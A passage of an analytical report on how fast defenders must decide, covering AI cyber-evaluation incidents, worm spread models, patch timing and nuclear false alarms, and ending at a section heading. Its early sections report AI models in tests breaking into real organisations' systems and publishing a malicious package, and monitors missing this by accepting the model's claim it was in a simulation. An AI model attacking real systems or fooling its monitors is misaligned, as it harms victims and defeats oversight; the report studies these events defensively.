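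A response could take longer than the total of 60 minutes 35 seconds. The first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be some time after the activity begins. The second 30 minutes depend on someone answering the page. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds within a short time. The 35 seconds start when staff give the order to halt, and they have to know which jobs to stop before they can give it. In July, finding every use of the models took ten days, and OpenAI has since been building tools to locate and stop tests across the company.

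A halt also leaves stolen passwords and new administrator accounts in place, and staff still have to deal with those.

OpenAI has automated the first response to faster attacks. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If an automatic stop also takes no more than 35 seconds, it could halt an eight-minute attack before it finishes, provided detection takes less than 7 minutes 25 seconds. People would still decide whether to restart the job.

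OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. It also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its defences. A hospital or bank under attack would find it much harder to pause, because it can't switch off the attacker's model and may have to shut down its own services instead.

### Anthropic's test incidents

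Anthropic took much longer to detect break-ins during its own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

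Anthropic found all three of these incidents on 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so it took 12 to 16 weeks to find. Anthropic's September assessment covers a fourth, which happened in January and was not discovered until August. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to review an alert, but no alert came. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

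Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking. It started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it had found only signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day. OpenAI's new rule is meant to produce the same order, with the pause before the firm answer. Anthropic had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, though, because it had just read about what could go wrong.

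In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's own security software removed it. An hour-long procedure that led to a pause 60 minutes 35 seconds after publication would have ended at about the same time as the removal, when the harm was largely over.

An alert might not have come at all. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records, those that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed this incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour.

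## Self-spreading malware and the time to patch before it

The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems during its hour online. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it, can reach tens of thousands in a few minutes. Each new copy searches for more machines to infect, so in the early stages, each minute that defenders delay lets the worm infect far more machines than the minute before.

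### Slammer

Slammer, the fastest worm on record when it appeared, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured its growth from the traffic it sent to monitored networks (*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. It infected at least 75,000 machines in all.

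The standard model of a worm's growth comes from the study of infectious disease:

dI/dt = KI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines at time t, and N is the number of vulnerable machines, including those already infected. K is the growth rate, the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per unit of time while almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The term 1 − I/N is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected, so growth slows as that share shrinks.

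Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/K seconds, where K is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per second. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so K was 0.693/8.5, or about 0.08 per second. At that rate, each infected machine found about five new victims a minute.

At Slammer's initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the number of infected machines would double about 7 times during a one-minute decision, growing by a factor of about 130. The doubling time is uncertain by one second either way, so the factor could be anywhere from 80 to 256. The worm would run out of machines to infect long before a ten-minute decision was over. Starting from one machine, it would reach 75,000 in about 16 doublings, which take 2 minutes 18 seconds at the initial rate.

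The cost of a minute's thought depends heavily on when the minute begins. Assuming one infected machine at the start, 75,000 vulnerable ones and a perfect response at the end of the minute, the equation gives:

| The one-minute decision begins | Infected at the start | Infected at the end | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1 | 130 | 0.2% |
| One minute after release | 130 | 14,400 | 19% |
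| Two minutes after release | 14,400 | 72,700 | 97% |

After about three minutes, the real worm spread more slowly than this because its own traffic clogged the networks it used. By then, the slowdown would have made little difference to anyone trying to stop the worm.

Administrators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the kind of traffic Slammer used. This was easy because almost nothing important depended on that traffic. If the worm had used ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

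*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concludes that the worm's speed ruled out any human response, which is true of the infections but too strong for the damage. The earliest blocking came long after almost every vulnerable machine had caught the worm. But Slammer carried no destructive code, and it caused cancelled flights and failed cash machines mainly by overloading networks. Blocking the traffic relieved the overload, so a response an hour late was still worth making. If Slammer had erased disks, a response that late would have saved little.

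### How quickly a defence would have to react

Slammer's predecessor, Code Red, left defenders much more time. In 2001 the number of machines it had infected doubled about every 37 minutes, so that number grew by only 2% during a one-minute decision and 21% during a ten-minute decision.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to find the longest reaction time that would still contain such a worm. They compared a defence that recognises the worm's code and blocks it everywhere with one that blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected. The reaction time runs from detection until the block takes effect, including any time people spend deciding.

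| Attempts per second by each infected machine | Blocking the worm's code | Blocking infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as for Code Red | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | |

Responding within the times for Code Red keeps infections to 1% of vulnerable machines, and responding within those for the worm ten times as fast keeps them to 10%. With the 360,000 vulnerable machines in the simulation, a worm making 1,000 attempts a second would double about every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly Slammer's rate. Defenders would therefore have had about two minutes to detect Slammer, decide what to do and respond.

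Even that is optimistic, because it assumes every network applies the block at the same moment. When only the 100 largest internet providers took part, a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the providers reacted. The worm kept spreading along the few routes they didn't cover.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, posed as ransomware but destroyed data and left machines unusable and unrecoverable, as Bekker (2018) explains in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare*. It started in Ukraine, where it brought down a large bank's network in 45 seconds and infected part of a transport hub's network in 16 seconds, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). InsideHook quotes Craig Williams of the network company Cisco: "By the second you saw it, your data center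 was already gone."

If the bank had received an alert at the first infection, and had needed only the 12 seconds that Microsoft's software took to isolate one workstation to cut off the affected part of its network, W would have been 45 − 0 − 12 = 33 seconds. Few organisations could disconnect so quickly. WIRED reports that staff at the shipping company Maersk took more than two hours to disconnect its global network.

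The times of 45 and 16 seconds are probably among the fastest, since a journalist has good reason to choose the most striking cases. They also describe single networks, and a company with offices in many countries may have longer before its last office is infected. But a disconnection that takes two hours could help only if the organisation had hundreds of times longer than the bank did.

Maersk's backups were better than people often suggest. Staff found copies of almost all the individual servers, three to seven days old, according to *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), but none of the roughly 150 domain controllers, which control which users may access which systems. Maersk had set up the domain controllers to copy their data to one another, which protects against the failure of any one of them but not against an attack that destroys them all at once.

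The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* recounts that one domain controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The office's connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, and nobody there had a British visa. So one employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

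The attack cost Maersk at least $250 million, and InsideHook puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion. An offline copy of one domain controller would have cost almost nothing by comparison. The power cut had the same effect as a holding action taken before the attack, and only one taken beforehand could have been in time.

### Worms in shared software

Worms can also spread through packages of ready-made code that programmers share. These worms usually move more slowly than Slammer, because they spread only when a programmer or an automatic system installs an infected package. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through the package registry npm, appeared on 14 September 2025. Researchers were warning programmers by the next day, and GitHub, which runs npm, had removed more than 500 infected packages by 22 September.

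A day is a long time for people to decide whether to remove a package, but a particular victim can suffer the main harm much sooner. Shai-Hulud stole passwords and access keys, and removing the package does not take them back. The victim can cancel them, but has to do so before somebody uses them to do something irreversible.

Attackers have since compromised packages at a faster pace. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 packages in one day, or one every five minutes on average. If a registry's staff spent an hour reviewing each case, at least a dozen people would have to work at once to keep up.

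Companies can easily gain time by waiting a few days before they install new versions of software packages. By then, other people will often have found a malicious package, and the registry may have removed it. But a new version may also fix a flaw that attackers are already using, and waiting would then leave the company exposed. Whether to wait therefore depends on how soon attackers start to exploit a known flaw.

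### The time before release

Microsoft released a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw, for the flaw Slammer used in the summer of 2002, about six months before Slammer spread. In March 2017, more than three months before the NotPetya attack, it released a patch for the main flaw that NotPetya used. Patching most of a network wasn't enough against NotPetya, because it could use one unpatched machine to reach patched ones.

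Organisations can be slow to patch even during an outbreak. Moore and colleagues report that after Code Red began spreading, it took 16 days for most of the affected machines to be fixed, and thousands still had the flaw after six weeks. A company that installs patches once a month will wait about 15 days on average to install a new one, even if every installation works. Some owners leave flaws unpatched for years. JADEPUFFER, for example, used one from 2021.

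Attackers now often need only days or hours. The most quoted figures measure different intervals:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Estimated mean of −7 days |
| CrowdStrike, January to June 2026 | Publication of code that demonstrates the flaw | Exploitation | 88% within 48 hours |
| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | Disclosure of the flaw | Exploitation | Fewer than ten days |
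| Microsoft, same period | Discovery in the wild | A working attack | Median below 24 hours |

In Mandiant's data, exploitation began on average a week before a patch existed, but defenders could still have had time to patch some flaws. If attackers exploited one flaw 40 days before its patch and two others 10 and 9 days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days, although two of the three patches came before exploitation. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. Still, fast patching can't be the whole defence, because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists, and exploited flaws were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

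CrowdStrike's 88% figure covers exploitation it observed of flaws with public demonstration code. The figure may slightly overstate the speed, because a flaw published in June had hardly any time to attract late attacks before the count ended. Early activity is also not always an attack. After researchers published code for one Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours were tests based on that code. But the company also found activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the disclosure.

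CrowdStrike's 3 August announcement (2026) gives more prominence to a 24-hour figure, which describes China-linked groups. CrowdStrike's fuller account names only two of those groups and one web application flaw. The 24-hour figure is good evidence of what capable attackers can do, but 48 hours is the better guide for an ordinary company.

Microsoft (2026) adds that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the software before and after the repair. AI makes this comparison faster. Attackers will therefore usually be able to exploit the flaw before owners who patch monthly have installed the repair.

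Owners don't have to win that race for every flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 entries to its list of flaws under attack between November 2025 and May 2026. Software makers and researchers published nearly 40,000 flaws in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026). The periods differ slightly and CISA's list is surely incomplete, but the share of flaws that attackers use is probably far below 10%.

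The calculation from the shutdown example also works for patches. Suppose that an untested patch has a 2% chance of breaking a service, at a cost of $500,000, and that three days of testing would reveal the problem. Installing the patch at once has an expected cost of $10,000. If a break-in would cost $10 million, testing first is cheaper only when the chance of a break-in during those three days is below 0.1%. The chance may well be lower than that for a flaw in an internal program that no attacker has shown interest in. It is probably much higher if the flaw is under active attack and the server is reachable from the internet, so in that case the company should patch immediately.

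A company that patches too late may still have time to stop an intruder. Microsoft reports that one ransomware group went from exploiting a flaw to deploying its ransomware in as little as 24 hours. If the alert came in the first hour, a typical security team would still have most of a day to respond. A worm like NotPetya could leave the same team less than a minute if the company had missed the patch.

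### What AI could change

AI is already helping people find flaws faster. Microsoft says the number of flaws published in 2026 is on course to roughly double, and it expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls. Coker reports that 24% of the incidents Microsoft saw in 2026 began with attacks on flaws in internet-facing applications, up from 15% in 2025, and that AI-assisted discovery is a likely reason. That is plausible, but the share could also have risen because other kinds of attack became rarer.

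Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Microsoft found several serious flaws in Windows in 2026 before anyone had exploited them, apparently by having AI review the code. Even when a software maker finds a flaw first, the patch still has to reach its customers, so AI could make organisations that update quickly safer and increase the danger to those that don't.

More flaws could also mean more programs worth attacking. Before Slammer, rare software had some protection from worms because a random search seldom found it. But Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

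A worm that adapts to each victim would be the larger change. Slammer used a single flaw and never changed, so one patch protected a machine and one rule blocked the worm. An adaptive worm could infect machines without that flaw, so N, the number of vulnerable machines, would be larger. Its code would also be harder to block. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if every copy looked different, blocking a worm by its code would work no better than blocking infected machines one by one. At Code Red's speed, the time to react would then fall from two hours to 20 minutes.

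AI can already carry out the kind of varied attack that such a worm would need, at least when nobody resists. Microsoft reports that two AI models completed a 32-step attack without human help on a simulated company network that had no defenders. In real operations, Microsoft still sees few AI-coordinated attacks, and people usually direct complicated attacks.

### What could slow an AI-driven worm

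A worm that relied on an AI agent to work out each attack would spread much more slowly than Slammer. JADEPUFFER's agent averaged 13.5 seconds a step in its logged episode. At that rate, a 32-step attack would take 7 minutes 12 seconds. If each copy attacked one machine at a time and always succeeded, the number of infected machines would double in that time.

Size could be an even greater obstacle. Slammer took up 376 bytes, so an infected machine could send out thousands of copies a second. A language model can take up many gigabytes, and sending a 20-gigabyte model over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost 27 minutes. Many of the machines that received it couldn't run it at a useful speed.

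| Worm | Doubling time | Growth during a ten-minute decision | Time to grow from 1 machine to 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Almost every vulnerable machine | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| Invented worm that takes 32 steps per victim | 7 minutes 12 seconds | 2.6 times | About 2 hours |
| Invented worm that copies a 20-gigabyte model | 27 minutes | 1.3 times | About 7 hours |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 1.2 times | About 10 hours |

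The last column assumes that the initial rate never slows. By these rough figures, people could decide how to respond to either hypothetical worm if they detected it early. But a single company could be compromised much sooner than the whole internet, and copying would be far faster inside a data centre with fast connections.

The worm might use AI that the victim already has access to instead of copying a model. Microsoft describes malware called "s1ngularity" that hijacked AI tools on programmers' computers to search for passwords and keys. It exposed about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Criminals also steal access to commercial AI services. In one case, CrowdStrike counted nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

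If a worm relied on a commercial AI service, the provider could ban its accounts, as Anthropic did with the spies in 2025. A burst of 200,000 requests is easy to notice, but the provider would still have to tell the worm apart from ordinary customers, and Anthropic's investigation took ten days, which would be far too long. A provider could act in time if it suspended suspicious accounts automatically and reviewed them afterwards, though this would interrupt some innocent customers.

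Such bans don't affect downloadable models, which Microsoft estimates are about seven months behind the leading closed models at coordinating attacks. This weakness in the defence would therefore appear soon after a closed model became capable enough.

None of these delays would help if attackers used AI only to find the flaw and then released a worm as small as Slammer. The worm would not need an AI model to spread, and people would again have about two minutes to detect it, decide what to do and respond. Networks would have to block it automatically, under rules people had approved before the outbreak.

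## Missile warning: how thirty minutes of flight become a few minutes of choice

Since the late 1950s, the US government has planned for the possibility that it might have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire its land-based nuclear missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. Planners noted early on that missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled after launch.

A missile fired from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine stationed nearby takes about 15, according to former launch officer Bruce Blair in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). A submarine very close to the coast might cut the flight to about ten minutes.

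### From launch to order

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites detect the first sign of an attack, the heat of a missile's burning motor, shortly after launch. Radars on the ground then track the missile. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack, analyses the data and sends its assessment to other command posts. If something looks threatening, duty officers confer by telephone. A "threat assessment conference" brings in senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" brings in the president. When the two senators published their findings in October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

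Radars detect the missiles much later than satellites do. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Blair gives times for the later stages. Warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to make a preliminary assessment. A commander may brief the president in as little as 30 seconds. After the president decides, the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and up to 400 missiles could leave their silos in less than five minutes.

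These figures allow a rough budget, if the satellites report one minute after launch:

| Minutes | Land-based missiles, satellites only | Land-based missiles, waiting for radar | Submarine missiles, satellites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Until the sensor reports | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Briefing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 | 5 |
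| Left for the president | 20.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Waiting for radar takes more time than all the other stages together. According to a National Security Archive collection (2019), a US naval officer told a government advisory committee in the early 1970s that a president would have about 20 minutes to decide, which matches the first column. Blair's figure of six minutes or less is close to the other two. Newer radars may detect missiles earlier, which would leave more time in the second column. If a submarine-launched missile took ten minutes to arrive, the time in the third column would shrink to 30 seconds.

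The budget also leaves out the time needed to wake the president and gather advisers. Blair reports that during exercises and real incidents, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none joined.

Other estimates of the president's share vary widely:

- Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, puts it at two to three minutes at best.
- Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, gave three to seven minutes for 1979.
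- Blair himself gave a maximum of ten minutes in The Japan Times (2017).
- NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes.

NTI's figure is higher mainly because it subtracts only the time needed to launch, two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Warning crews and commanders have to do their work in the same 18 to 28 minutes.

Analysts have also disagreed about how long the launch itself would take. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes Blair as saying that land-based missiles would fire within two minutes of an order for an immediate response. In 1975 the research organisation RAND allowed seven minutes for them to reach high altitude. An earlier study by the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes to send and carry out the order, which Blair considered far too long. If McDonnell Douglas had been right,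 a president who waited for radar would have been three and a half minutes past the deadline before beginning to deliberate.

A submarine attack could also end the time for a decision before any missile reached a silo, by destroying the people and equipment needed to send the order. A 1981 Pentagon study considered an attack that would hit command and communications systems three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. It found no combination of equipment and procedures that would leave enough time to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order.

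### How long false alarms took to resolve

In several false alarms, someone had good evidence of the mistake within about five minutes, but the alarm took much longer to end:

| Alarm | Good evidence that it was false | Formal end or full certainty |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | Within 1 minute | Under 6 minutes, or 8 |
| 3 June 1980, failed chip | 3 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 6 June 1980, the same chip | 3.5 minutes | 17 minutes |
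| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | Under 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| January 1995, research rocket | Minutes | About half an hour in one account |
| January 2018, Hawaii | About 3 minutes | 38 minutes |

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. Press accounts blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter that officers at other command posts noticed contradictions within a minute and that the conference judged the attack false in under six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that the attack was false.

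Either figure falls just inside the deadline on Blair's timings, by which a president would have had to decide within about nine and a half minutes of the first alert (three minutes for assessment, half a minute for the briefing and six for the decision). Gates later recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received one call about 250 missiles and another about 2,200, and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call ended the alarm.

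The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a routine message that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, to check that the lines worked, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The analyst Pavel Podvig pieced together the night from several official accounts, which disagree in places, for the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023):

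| Minutes after the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command, which runs the bombers, sees 2 submarine missiles on its screen, then 200 |
| 2 | It sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command sees 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's command centre sees 200 submarine missiles |
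| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a first conference |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |

If the attack had been real, submarine missiles would have landed about 15 minutes before minute 32. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called in senior commanders to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and I agree, because every command post already believed the data were wrong. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported that officials told the press the alert had lasted three minutes. That is a fair estimate of how long NORAD took to find the answer, but everyone else took longer to act on it.

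Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again. The conference ended after four minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

Starting the engines was a holding action that gave the bombers a better chance of escaping a real attack, and the crews could switch them off again with little harm done. But an opponent could mistake such steps for preparations to attack. After the 1979 alarm, in which ten fighters took off, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

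Some warnings involved real missiles. In March 1980, the possible path of one Soviet test missile included Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### Petrov, the Norwegian rocket and Hawaii

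Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that checked the warnings, judged the alarm false in under five minutes because he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles (Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). Radar operators had also seen no missiles. But Petrov told the BBC that he was certain only 23 minutes later, when no warheads had arrived (BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*).

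Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig explains that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, that the alert went up the chain automatically, and that Soviet leaders would have waited for actual nuclear explosions before firing. Petrov still judged well under pressure, but others would have had time to correct a mistake.

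On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) sets out the conflicting accounts. A former Russian diplomat said the alarm reached the briefcase and ended within minutes, once the situation was clear. Podvig doubts that it reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. James Woolsey, the US director of central intelligence, told Congress that the Russian reaction was less than a full alert, according to the Nuclear Museum. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how a leader decides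 in six minutes, because Yeltsin may not have had to decide anything.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a Hawaii state employee mistook a drill for a real attack and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. Within about three minutes, the military had confirmed to the state that there was no missile. The correction reached phones 38 minutes after the alert, which is longer than a missile from North Korea would have taken to arrive. The delay was partly because the state had no message ready for cancelling a false alert.

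### What exposed the false alarms

Independent sensors were the most important safeguard. In 1979 and 1980, the false missiles appeared in data that came through NORAD's computers, but the satellites and radars that sent data directly to other command posts showed no missiles.

A second sensor can help expose false alarms. If two sensors each produce one false alarm a year, at random, and each alarm lasts ten minutes, their alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But this holds only if nothing can trigger both at once. If both sets of data pass through one faulty computer, the second sensor adds no protection, and an enemy who can feed false data into both sensors could make them agree.

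Duty officers also knew what a real attack should look like. In June 1980 the missile counts on their screens followed no logical pattern and differed from one command post to another. In 1979 this knowledge didn't help, because the test data imitated an all-out attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* takes its title from that resemblance. Petrov's rule that nobody attacks with only a few missiles isn't safe either. In 1995 some in Russia feared that a single high-altitude explosion could blind the radars before a larger attack.

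The warning crews also had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days, on top of 3,703 routine ones. This practice helps crews recognise harmless events but can also make them complacent. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by how calmly officials treated false alerts.

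NORAD removed some of the causes by taking the missile count out of its routine message and building a separate site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The comparison takes a little time at the start, but could have prevented both June alerts.

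### Launching on warning or waiting

The president has only minutes to decide because the land-based missiles are in fixed silos that an enemy can target. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and Blair says they can wait months for orders. If enough of them would survive a first strike to retaliate, a president who doubts a warning can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

In the earlier threshold, C / (C + L), survivable forces reduce L, the harm from waiting. If launching by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles, the president should launch only when a warning is more than 99% likely to be real. If the silos held the country's only nuclear weapons, leaders might think losing them would be half as bad as a mistaken launch, and the threshold would fall to 67%.

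Supporters of launching on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive, argue that it deters a first strike because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, and as defence secretary later in the decade he supported adding such an option to the US war plan. Reagan's policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would use the option, without relying on it irrevocably.

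William Odom, a White House military adviser, objected in 1979 that the warning systems weren't good enough and that American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The false alarm a few weeks later supported his first point, although the satellites also helped expose the error. A 1978 Pentagon study acknowledged that a president could decide within a few minutes, but concluded that policy should not require it.

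In 1975 RAND proposed a compromise in which the United States would build the ability to launch on warning but not announce it as policy, because the mere possibility would deter an enemy. The weakness is that officers train for whatever option exists. General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, said that in practice the military had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair called this pressure "jamming" the president and wanted to scrap the silo missiles.

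I think Blair was right that the country shouldn't depend on a six-minute decision, but submarines don't fully solve the problem. An attack that destroyed the president and the command centres could leave them without orders. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with this partly by giving military commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, which weakened civilian control. Blair preferred to make protecting command and communications the first priority.

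The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. This removed the need to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving. But it made the launch decision depend on a few people and on conditions set in advance.

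Experts disagree about whether Russia would now launch on warning. Podvig says its standard procedure is to wait for explosions on Russian territory, while Blair argued that launching on warning had become central to Russian plans.

### Seconds instead of minutes: the Patriot cases

Crews who defend against short-range missiles have far less time. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on radars, and the jet's identification system did not respond. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

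On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The US Defense Science Board later reviewed the system's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, even a small error rate could produce more false targets than real ones.

The battery that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop, but the crew had little besides the software's classification to base a decision on. A better second source of information would probably have helped more than another ten seconds. The crew also could not take a harmless interim step, like starting a bomber's engines, because a real missile could have killed them while they waited.

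### Who decides, and on what information

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Neither commitment guarantees that the person deciding will have enough time or reliable information.

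Podvig uses the 1980 alarms to argue that a human in the loop guarantees very little. Officers could see from the satellites and radars that nothing was coming, but they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. They might have trusted a sophisticated assessment from an AI system even more. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD didn't know how the system had reached its conclusion.

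### What carries over to AI attacks

Defending against an AI attack involves similar stages of detection, assessment, decision and response, but most companies are far slower at assessment. NORAD's officers needed three to six minutes in 1979 and 1980, while a typical security team takes one to two hours to pick up and investigate an alert. Companies are slower partly because they have more alerts to check. NORAD held a conference about a possible threat every four days, while the median organisation in Kohgadai's survey receives about 100 alerts a day. A company could get closer to NORAD's speed by choosing a few alerts that signal the worst attacks and keeping someone on duty to check only those.

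Security teams can also use independent evidence, but they have to protect it. A cloud over Montana could not alter the radar data, but an AI agent with administrator rights may be able to change the logs a team would use to check an alert. A separate copy of those logs that the main network's administrators can't edit would serve as the second sensor.

Offline backups give a company some of the benefit that missile submarines give a nuclear state. A company that can restore its systems can take the time to investigate a doubtful alarm before acting on it, unless the threat is data theft, which backups can't undo.

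The largest difference is that officers can calculate when a missile will land once its motor has burned out, but nobody can calculate how long an AI agent will take to reach its goal. The Amazon attacker took eight minutes to gain administrator rights and the agents at Hugging Face took nearly 13 hours, and a defender could not have told from the first alert whether the attack would be fast or slow. Security teams therefore need to plan for a fast attack until they have evidence that it is slow.

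Missile launches are also visible from space within about a minute, while intruders in Mandiant's cases stayed hidden for a median of 14 days. Petrov could treat a small alert as a sign of a false alarm because a real nuclear attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles. That reasoning doesn't work for cyberattacks, because a serious break-in can begin with a single login.

A president would usually have a short list of possible attackers, but Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed its break-in. Not knowing the attacker matters for retaliation but takes up little decision time, because a team can disconnect a machine without knowing who is attacking it. Disconnecting a machine is also reversible, so the team can act on much weaker evidence than a president would need to launch a missile.

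## Automated trading: failures in minutes and pauses that bring people back in

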